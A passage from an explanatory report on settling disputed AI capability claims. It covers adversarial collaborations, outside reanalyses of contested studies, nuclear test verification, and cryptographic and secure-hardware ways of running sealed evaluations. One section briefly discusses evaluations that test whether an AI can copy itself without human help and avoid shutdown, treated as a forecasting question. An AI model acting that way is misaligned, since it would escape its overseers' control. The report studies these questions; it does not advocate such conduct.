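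Still, the work was useful to people who had not taken sides. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the most one can hope for from a successful adversarial collaboration is that "other people may change their ...". Outsiders can also check some of the data, because *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* makes the magnetic recordings available. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of the two theories, planned in monkeys and mice.

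The project took seven years from the first plans to publication. Opponents who want to test an AI model together will need to work much faster to finish before the developer withdraws it.

### What participants say about the method

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. Most said the work was harder and took longer than an ordinary project of similar size, largely because the two sides had to argue over every choice of method. Most also said the result was better than their other work, and nobody said it was worse. Serious conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of those had reservations.

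About a third said someone had changed their mind, and about a quarter said nobody had. The rest gave more complicated answers. Many had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, as Hertwig and Kahneman had. No one said the results favoured the other side, but five complained their opponents had not changed their views enough.

These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Nobody who had abandoned a project responded, and the only failed project that Isch and colleagues had identified ended with the two sides publishing separate papers. Other failures may have gone unrecorded, so no one knows how often these collaborations fail. The survey also relied on respondents' accounts of their own work, and two of its three authors, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, promote adversarial collaboration and have taken part in it.

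The people who agree to take part may also be unusual. Isch and colleagues suggest that researchers who doubt their own theory are less willing to put it to a joint test. A company that privately expects its model to fail has the same reason to refuse. If the leading figures on one side won't take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people close to them. For an AI test, that might be an independent engineer who builds products on the company's model and believes its claims.

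Participants advised choosing opponents who are willing to learn something, involving an arbiter, and writing everything down. Some treated the initial agreement almost as a contract. They also recommended including junior researchers, who have less invested in the theories. One arbiter hid from herself which experimental condition was which until she had analyzed and written up the results. Another approach was to negotiate with each side in a separate email thread when tempers rose.

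### AI sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to a disagreement about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

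Before the project, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, debating and forecasting, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Some of this small change was unrelated to the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

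Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they failed to agree. The organisers therefore asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. The best crux was whether a capability evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would show that an AI system could do dangerous things such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown.

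This question worked better than the others because both groups cared about the answer. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their forecasts. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if AI kept improving for years without showing these abilities.

Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

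An example from the report helps to explain why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise their estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. The average is still 1%:

0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0

A yes would more than triple this person's estimate but still leave it more than 20 points below that of someone who puts the risk at 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if one question could resolve most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less to begin with.

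The typical member of each group thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the groups disagreed about what would follow, including when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A capability evaluation can show whether a model is able to copy itself, but people who accept the result can still disagree about how dangerous that is. Opponents who want a test to settle something should choose a claim about what a model can do, and argue about the consequences separately.

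### AI as an assistant to both sides

AI can also help opponents design a test. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models in a dispute over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd of photographs. The models extracted the competing claims from the debate, organised them and suggested initial experiments. Researchers on both sides then refined the proposed experiments into two preregistered studies.

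People overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses grew closer. The AI may not have caused this, because the study included no comparison with a collaboration that didn't use it. The summary published in June 2026 also suggests that an AI acting as an impartial observer can strengthen people's sense of fairness.

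### An illustration: a week of software work

None of the projects above tested what an AI model can do, so this invented example shows how opponents could use the procedure for a capability claim. A company says its new model "can do a week of a software engineer's work", and a critic says it can't. They can't yet settle the dispute, because neither has said what kind of work they mean, how often the model must succeed, or who decides whether the work is good enough.

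They appoint an arbiter and agree on the following terms:

- **Tasks.** The arbiter selects 20 tasks from 20 private software projects. An engineer has already completed each one in 30 to 50 hours, so nobody can later say that a task was impossible or too short. Neither side sees the tasks beforehand.
- **Set-up.** The company chooses the prompts and the scaffold, because the claim is about the best the model can do. It must hand them over before the arbiter selects the tasks. The model gets one attempt at each task, with no human help, and may cost no more than an engineer's weekly pay.
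- **Scoring.** An attempt succeeds if two of three experienced engineers would accept the work with less than an hour of corrections. They also grade the human engineers' work, without knowing which is which.
- **Predictions.** The company predicts that the model will succeed on at least 60% of such tasks. The critic predicts 20% at most.

The next question is when to stop. Each success is three times as likely if the company's 60% is right than if the critic's 20% is (0.6 / 0.2). Each failure is half as likely (0.4 / 0.8). So after *s* successes and *f* failures, the evidence favours the company by a ratio of

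3ˢ / 2ᶠ

The parties agree to stop when the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in either direction. They check it after 10 tasks and, if necessary, again after 20. Six successes in ten give 3⁶ / 2⁴, or about 46 to 1 in the company's favour, while five give only about 8 to 1. The rule therefore works out as follows:

| | Company's prediction wins | Critic's prediction wins | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 tasks | 6 or more successes | 2 or fewer | Run 10 more |
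| After 20 tasks | 10 or more successes | 6 or fewer | Report as undecided |

Before signing, both sides should work out how often this rule would mislead them. If the tasks are independent of one another, the chances are:

| Model's true success rate | Company wins | Critic wins | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 40% | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 89% | 2% | 10% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

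The rule works well if either side is right, but if the true success rate is 40%, both sides are wrong and the rule still produces a winner 59% of the time. More tasks would help, but week-long tasks take a lot of work to find and grade. An easier safeguard is to publish the number of successes with an error bar alongside the verdict, so that readers don't take 10 successes out of 20 as proof of a 60% success rate.

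The parties also need rules for accidents. If a test environment breaks, the arbiter doesn't see the attempt's score until after deciding whether to replace the task, so the score can't influence the decision. If one side pulls out, the arbiter publishes the results so far and says who left.

Finally, each side writes down what it will do if it loses. The company agrees to stop making the claim about this version of the model, and the critic agrees to state publicly that the model met the standard. Neither has to concede anything about later models, or about whether AI will replace software engineers. Each may then propose one further test, perhaps with a different scaffold or a larger budget, and the arbiter will publish those results too.

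## Contested findings handed to an outside body

In the hypothetical software test, both sides trust an arbiter to choose the tasks and keep the records. People have made similar arrangements in real disputes where money or national security was at stake. In the cases below, an institute reanalysed two studies of air pollution, and a university had two teams review a surgical product. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure their nuclear tests, without a neutral body.

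### Air pollution and deaths

In the 1990s, two American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study of 552,138 adults, based on American Cancer Society records, found a difference of 17%.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used both studies in 1997 to support new limits on fine particles. Critics suspected that smoking or lack of exercise explained the deaths, and industry and members of Congress wanted the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard and the Cancer Society asked a third party, the Health Effects Institute, to organise a reanalysis. The institute received half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines.

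According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the institute's board appointed nine experts, none of whom had worked on the disputed studies, to choose who would check them. The experts picked a Canadian team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, from 13 applicants. They also checked the leading applicants for advocacy work and close ties to the original researchers. People from industry, government, universities and campaign groups commented on the plan before the main analysis.

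Everyone involved signed an agreement about the data. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies of the data at the end. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments alongside the report, but took no part in the reanalysis. The institute promised at the start to publish all the findings.

The team first checked the records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. A relative risk of 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher.

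| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original relative risk | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The team then tried other methods and added variables such as marital status, income and water hardness. Most of these changes made little difference, but the link between particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities or included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The link remained, but the team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

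The two studies differed from each other far more than either differed from its reanalysis. If risk rises by a constant proportion, the original figures imply about 13% more deaths for every 10 micrograms of particles in the Six Cities Study and 7% in the Cancer Society study. The close match in the table therefore doesn't show that either study estimated the size of the effect correctly.

Krewski later joined C. Arden Pope, one of the original researchers, in a further analysis of the Cancer Society data, by Pope, Burnett and colleagues. But the political fight went on. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how Congress and the EPA itself attacked the Six Cities Study for relying on "secret science". In 2018, the EPA proposed a rule called "Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science". Enstrom (2018) supported it, citing his own reanalysis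 of the Cancer Society data, which had found no robust link between fine particles and deaths.

The institute's reanalysis could not settle this later dispute. It had tested whether the results held up, but critics were now asking whether regulators should rely on data that the public can't see. The reanalysis had depended on a confidentiality agreement that kept the data from the public.

### Two reviews of a bone-growth product

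Surgeons use Medtronic's Infuse, which contains a protein that stimulates bone growth, to help vertebrae grow together. The usual alternative is a graft from the patient's hip. In June 2011, The Spine Journal published reports alleging that researchers in Medtronic's trials had failed to report complications and that the company had not disclosed its financial ties to those researchers (BioCentury, *InFuse Bone Graft*, 2013). Congress was also investigating, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Independent reviews find less benefit, more harm than first reported* (2013).

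That August, Medtronic agreed to give its data to the Yale University Open Data Access Project. It paid Yale $2.5 million, without conditions according to the trade publication Orthopedics This Week. Yale invited applications and chose teams from the University of York in Britain and Oregon Health & Science University.

*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compares the two reviews. Both teams received the same questions and funding, and records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials. Neither team saw the other's methods or findings before publication, and both had to send any questions for Medtronic through Yale. A Medtronic representative was among the reviewers who commented on the drafts.

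Both teams registered their plans publicly only in February 2012, more than two months after receiving the data, and the registered versions left out the detailed methods of analysis. Each team gave Yale a full protocol, but a sceptic could not confirm from the public registration that the team had chosen its methods before seeing any results.

The table compares patients who received the product with those who did not. A figure above 1 means the outcome was more common with the product, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

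| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | Surgery from the front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24). From the back: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York reported that the product made fusion more likely, and Oregon reported no significant difference. York combined all types of surgery, while Oregon analysed them separately, which left fewer patients in each comparison. Combining Oregon's two results in the standard way gives about 1.10 (interval 0.97 to 1.25), which is close to York's estimate but just short of statistical significance. York also obtained patient records from a trial that Medtronic had not funded. Oregon knew about this trial but did not ask for its records.

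The York and Oregon reviews had nearly matching cancer results at 48 months. Only Oregon reported the 24-month result, which was statistically significant, so someone who read York's review alone would have missed it. Oregon advised caution because the cancers were of different kinds. The absolute risk was low in both reviews.

York found less pain at 24 months with the product, but judged the improvement too small to matter to patients. Oregon also found statistically significant improvements in back pain and disability after surgery from the front, but concluded that the product had "no proven clinical advantage" over a bone graft. York advised doctors to explain the benefits and risks and let patients choose, while Oregon found it hard to say when anyone should use the product.

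Christine Laine, editor of the journal that published both reviews, treated them as agreeing and wrote that they should temper enthusiasm for the product, according to Medical Xpress' *Previous studies overstated evidence on Medtronic spinal fusion product, review finds* (2013). Healio (2013) reports that the Oregon review also found biased reporting in the early studies that Medtronic had financed. Medtronic had therefore paid for a review that damaged it, which makes it harder to argue that its money bought the result.

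Surgeons who favoured the product could still cite York's fusion result, especially for patients whose bones might otherwise fail to join. Low and colleagues, who include members of both review teams and Yale's project, disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the two reviews. It isn't clear whether Medtronic accepted the conclusions. Yale opened the data to other researchers, so a critic of either review could run a third analysis.

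### A nuclear test measured by both sides

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty, but both countries said they were observing it. During the 1980s, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the accusations to a calibration problem. American analysts estimated the power of a Soviet test from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula based on tests in Nevada and the Sahara. The hot rock under Nevada weakens such waves, so an equally powerful explosion at a Soviet site looks larger. The formula put one 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977, an Air Force panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting,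 but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested.

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic measurement with an American method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The blast crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. US officials said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic methods.

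In December 1987, the two governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would set off one bomb at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured the explosion. In a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the US said it hoped to give the Soviets the information they needed to accept CORRTEX. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September, according to a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists.

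In Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured the same test at 140 kilotons. The results were compatible, because the highest CORRTEX reading was 16% above the Soviet figure, well within the method's claimed margin of error. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the American method had caught the Americans cheating, but the US chief negotiator said that neither side had a problem with the result. Without an allowance for error, one of them could have called it a violation.

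The governments then signed a detailed protocol in June 1990. It allowed each side to use both methods on any test that the other planned at more than 50 kilotons (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974).

The protocol also protected the host from spying and the visitors from tampering. For the cable method, visitors could bring two identical sets of equipment, and the host chose which one they would use. That set stayed under both sides' seals until the visitors needed it, and the host could inspect the other in private for up to 30 days. Visitors could not look inside the container that held the bomb. They gave the host a copy of their seismic data, and both sides signed a factual report that listed any unresolved questions. The visitors paid most of their own costs, while the host paid to prepare the site. Neither side could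 publish the visitors' measurements without the other's consent.

Two AI companies could make a similar arrangement, each testing the other's models with its own scaffolds. Like the nuclear scientists, each would measure what the other's system did without learning how it was built.

Both governments accepted the nuclear arrangement. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the experiments for this. But relations had already improved under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, which made the experiments and the treaty easier to agree on. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American physicists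 rather than the monitoring methods.

Outsiders got much less from the experiment. The US refused to release yield data from the joint test in Kazakhstan and five earlier Soviet tests, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviets had given permission. Independent scientists therefore could not use those tests to check the seismic method.

### A review that the government rejected

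An outside review in the same nuclear dispute failed to persuade the people it was meant to inform. In May 1988, three months before the Nevada test, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a study of seismic monitoring. It concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurements. The study also undercut the accusations of cheating, because the few Soviet tests that appeared to exceed 150 kilotons did so only by as much as random error would explain.

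Van der Vink and Paine show why seismic measurement could be better than officials claimed. The factor of 2 applied to one type of seismic wave, but an explosion produces several types whose random errors are independent. If each type gives an estimate accurate to within a factor *K*, then combining *Z* of them gives an uncertainty factor of

*K* to the power of 1/√*Z*

With *K* = 2 and three types of wave, the factor falls to about 1.5. Calibrating the formula at the Soviet test site would reduce the error further.

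Reagan administration officials told a congressional hearing in June 1988 that the study was "flawed". They offered no technical evidence, even when the committee later asked for it. The director of the arms control agency repeated the charge of likely violations that month. The White House had rejected a proposal to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

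Later evidence supported the study. A Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and a seismic station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones. Although the station was distant and the signals were weak, all four of its yield estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures, the accuracy officials had claimed for CORRTEX.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials wanted to keep testing weapons and used doubts about measurement to delay a complete ban. Both were critics of American policy, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But they quote a former Pentagon official who described the strategy in much the same way. Better measurement would not have persuaded anyone whose real objection was to a test ban.

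### What might explain acceptance

| | Air pollution | Medtronic | Joint nuclear measurements | 1988 seismic study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The institute, funded by the EPA and the vehicle industry | Medtronic | Under the 1990 protocol, mostly the visiting side | Congress |
| Who chose the checkers | The institute's expert panel | Yale | Each government chose its own | Congress's research office |
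| Access to confidential material | Personal records, under strict limits | Patient records and internal reports | The test site, but not the bomb's design | No new access to Soviet test sites |
| Publication | Promised in advance | Both reviews published | Only if both sides agreed | Published |
| Response | The link survived, but the political fight continued | The journal's editor accepted it; Medtronic's view is unclear | Both governments accepted the arrangement | The administration rejected it |

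Only the air-pollution reanalysis was funded by both a regulator and an industry it regulated. Medtronic paid for its own reviews but let Yale choose the reviewers, who reached conclusions Medtronic would not have wanted. Giving up control over who does the checking may therefore matter more than sharing the cost, though one case can't establish that. AI companies and their evaluators also have to decide who pays and who controls publication.

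The two governments could satisfy each other without a promise to publish, because each had its own measurements. Such a promise matters more to people who take no part in the check. The Nevada readings became public through a newspaper report, but anyone could read the Health Effects Institute's full account, including the results that weakened the original findings.

The administration had not asked for the rejected study or agreed to its terms, whereas Harvard, Medtronic and the two governments had all agreed to a check before they knew the result. Such an agreement may make a result harder to reject later, but it may also show that the parties were already willing to settle. They were also under pressure to agree. Medtronic faced a congressional investigation, and the EPA had urged Harvard to share its data.

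Four cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, especially since the three more successful ones are well known partly because they produced results. When a company or government refuses to let anyone check, there is usually no report to compare with these.

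## Letting an opponent check a test without giving the test away

Harvard and the American Cancer Society let an outside team check their air-pollution studies without publishing participants' records. AI evaluators and developers also have secrets to protect. Published questions can end up in training data, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Some questions, such as those about making weapons, are also dangerous to publish. Developers guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because they are very expensive to produce and easy to copy.

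Testing a closed model has usually required either the evaluator or the developer to take a risk. An evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary interface sends the developer the questions in plain text, and has to trust any promise not to keep them. If the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights instead, the evaluator could leak them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing needs to protect both sides, and that current methods protect evaluators less well than developers.

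### What an evaluator can release

An evaluator can release part of a test. Each kind of material answers different objections.

| Released | What an opponent can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total scores only | Whether the stated ranking follows from the scores | Very little |
| Score on each question, without its text | Averages, error bars and weighting, and whether a few questions decide the result | Little |
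| Transcripts of the model's answers | Whether answers were cut off, misread or badly judged | They often give away the questions |
| Code, prompts and settings | Whether the set-up was fair, by running it on other questions | They may show how to get around a model's safeguards |
| Questions and answer key | Whether the questions are solvable, the key is right and the test suits the claim | Models may train on them |

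An evaluator can release these in any order. For example, it can publish its code and prompts while keeping the questions secret. Scores on individual questions are a good place to start because they take little effort to release. With them, critics could have recalculated the lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek without seeing CAISI's private benchmark.

An opponent can also analyse material without seeing it. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, participants wrote code to predict which questions an AI system would answer correctly. They could practise on published data, and the organisers then ran their code on unreleased responses. An evaluator could likewise run an opponent's scoring script on sealed transcripts, but would have to limit the output to a few numbers so that the script could not copy out the questions.

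### Confidential review at a conference

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019, which other conferences then adopted. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS go further for papers that argue a powerful model is safe enough to release or below some danger threshold. Their proposal also covers any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, but not ordinary benchmark scores that nobody uses to justify a decision.

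Authors would list each safety claim, say exactly which system they tested and how, and choose a level of disclosure:

- **Public.** Anyone can get what they need to rerun the test. This is the default.
- **Controlled.** A confidential panel examines the material, and the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy.
- **Restricted.** Nobody outside can examine the material. The authors may mention the result as background, but can't use it to claim that a model is below a threshold.

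The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on each paper it reviewed. In an invented example, a company claims, based on 2,400 secret prompts, that its model gives little help with making weapons. The panel supports the claim but reports that the AI judge disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that nobody tested the model with an agent scaffold. A critic could use both points without seeing the prompts.

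Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper, and would start with at most five papers per conference. Panel members would have to be independent of the companies, but some would come from national AI institutes. A Chinese developer might not trust a panel that included American officials, so letting each side nominate a member would help in a dispute between rivals.

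### How much of the model an evaluator sees

Evaluators also need to say how much access they had to the model. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
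|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word | Substantial |
| AL3 | See all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive |

At AL1, an opponent can repeat a test and look for a better prompt. The probabilities available at AL2 make results less noisy, but an outsider can also use them to work out details of the model's design. AL3 is most useful against the objection that a model can do more than it showed, because the evaluator can retrain the model to bring out abilities that prompts miss.

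An evaluator also needs time, because a few days leave little chance to find and fix the kind of bug that lowered Singapore's first score for Llama. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while evaluations at the upper end last more than 20 working days.

A company is unlikely to give a direct rival AL3 access. Charnock and colleagues warn that even independent evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another.

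### Sealing the questions

An evaluator can prove that it didn't change a secret test by publishing a fingerprint of it, which cryptographers call a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or find a second file that matches. The procedure could work like this:

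1. The evaluator attaches a long random number to each question and its answer key, then computes the fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a question and checking the guess.
2. It publishes all the fingerprints before it runs the test.
3. After the run, it publishes fingerprints of the full record for each question, including the text the model received, its answer and the score.
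4. The two sides pick some of the questions at random, using a method that neither controls.
5. The evaluator reveals those questions, their random numbers and their records. The opponent recomputes the fingerprints and checks that the model received the questions the evaluator had sealed.

Suppose a test has 400 sealed questions, and the evaluator secretly replaced 10 of them during the run. The opponent opens 100 at random, leaving 300 closed. It will miss the cheating only if all 10 altered questions are among those 300. The chance of that is

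(300/400) × (299/399) × … × (291/391) = 0.054

The opponent catches at least one altered question about 95% of the time. If the evaluator had altered only two questions, the chance of catching at least one would be 44%, but two questions can't move the score by more than half a point.

By the same calculation, if the opponent's experts check the 100 opened questions and find no errors in the answer key, there are probably no more than about 10 errors in all 400. But the evaluator must then replace the opened questions, because they are no longer secret. Opening only 25 would keep most of the test secret, but if 10 questions had been altered, the opened set would include at least one of them only about half the time.

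A dishonest evaluator could still seal several tests and mention only the one whose result it liked. To prevent this, the parties can agree on one public register and require the evaluator to report the result of every test sealed in it. The evaluator could also invent the model's answers, since a fingerprint shows only that a record hasn't changed. If the model is closed, its developer still sees the questions when the evaluator runs the test.

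### Tests written half by each side

An opponent may accept that a test is unaltered and still think the questions favour the other side. To address this, two companies could each write, say, 200 questions, seal them, and then have both models answer all 400.

| | Company A's questions | Company B's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 65% | 60% |

Model A's 15-point lead on its own company's questions is weak evidence, because Company A may have trained it on similar ones. Its 10-point lead on Company B's questions is stronger evidence. The 95% margin of error on that lead is about 9 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. If each model had led on its own company's half, the companies would have learned that the ranking depended on who wrote the questions.

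Each side should have to supply a worked solution to every question it writes. Otherwise it could write questions that no model can answer. Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" accidentally included some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution.

### A custodian with blind data

Someone has to run both models on both halves without passing on the questions. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a blind-data programme that began in July 2026, could do part of this job. Researchers supply NIST with datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model on the same data in the same way. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party and plans to publish each model's name and scores with measures of uncertainty. It has decades of experience testing technologies such as biometrics.

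The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to accept very few new tests and models in the first of four phases. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay away.

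Because CAISI is part of NIST, two American companies might accept NIST as a custodian more readily than DeepSeek would.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware offers a way to run a test without giving anyone, even a custodian, both sides' secrets. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use one:

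1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. It also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. The report must include a new random number from the party, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
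4. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted.
5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

If part of one side's code is secret, software can check that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

In 2024, Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and the non-profit OpenMined tried this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing real secrets. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as the first practical test between two organisations on Nvidia's H100 enclaves.

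A year later, in *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

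Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the full version scored 58.9% on a GPU. Each answered 500 questions, so chance could explain part of the gap. An enclave would correctly attest the lower score, but that score would apply only to the compressed model.

The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had let outsiders test its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without revealing their questions to the company. The testers were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, a benchmark organisation, that no model had processed before. Both tests were about harmful content rather than capability,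 but the method would be the same for capability tests.

A hostile party would find gaps in the Google pilot. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. Google was the cloud provider, and it also owned the model and ran the service that verified the attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Trask and colleagues disclose these problems, and AVERI accepted them. Two rivals could avoid some of them by using a cloud that neither owns.

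The pilot also used far less hardware than the largest models need. It ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro would fill at least 20 such chips at one byte per parameter. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on confidential testing. The method may need little extra computing. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the increase below 5%, although *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes experiments in which encrypted transfers between processors slowed the work. Legal agreements and code review took more effort in the pilot than computing did.

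Enclaves can also have security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model and the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that its model produced certain answers without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove a benchmark score this way.

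The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It then runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary calculations can round differently from one run to the next. A program turns every step into equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them, using the fingerprint but not the weights. If any step is wrong, the check almost certainly fails.

These proofs have become much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a new system and compares it with others, including Anthropic's FlashProve.

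| System | Largest model (parameters) | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, with about 16 billion used per token | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving the answers on a 400-question test, at 4,096 tokens each, would cost about $26 and take just over ten hours on one GPU. But Solberg intends Sable for open-weight models, because the proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, or 50 such tests. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, which could be the final letter of a multiple-choice answer but not the reasoning before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser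 standard.

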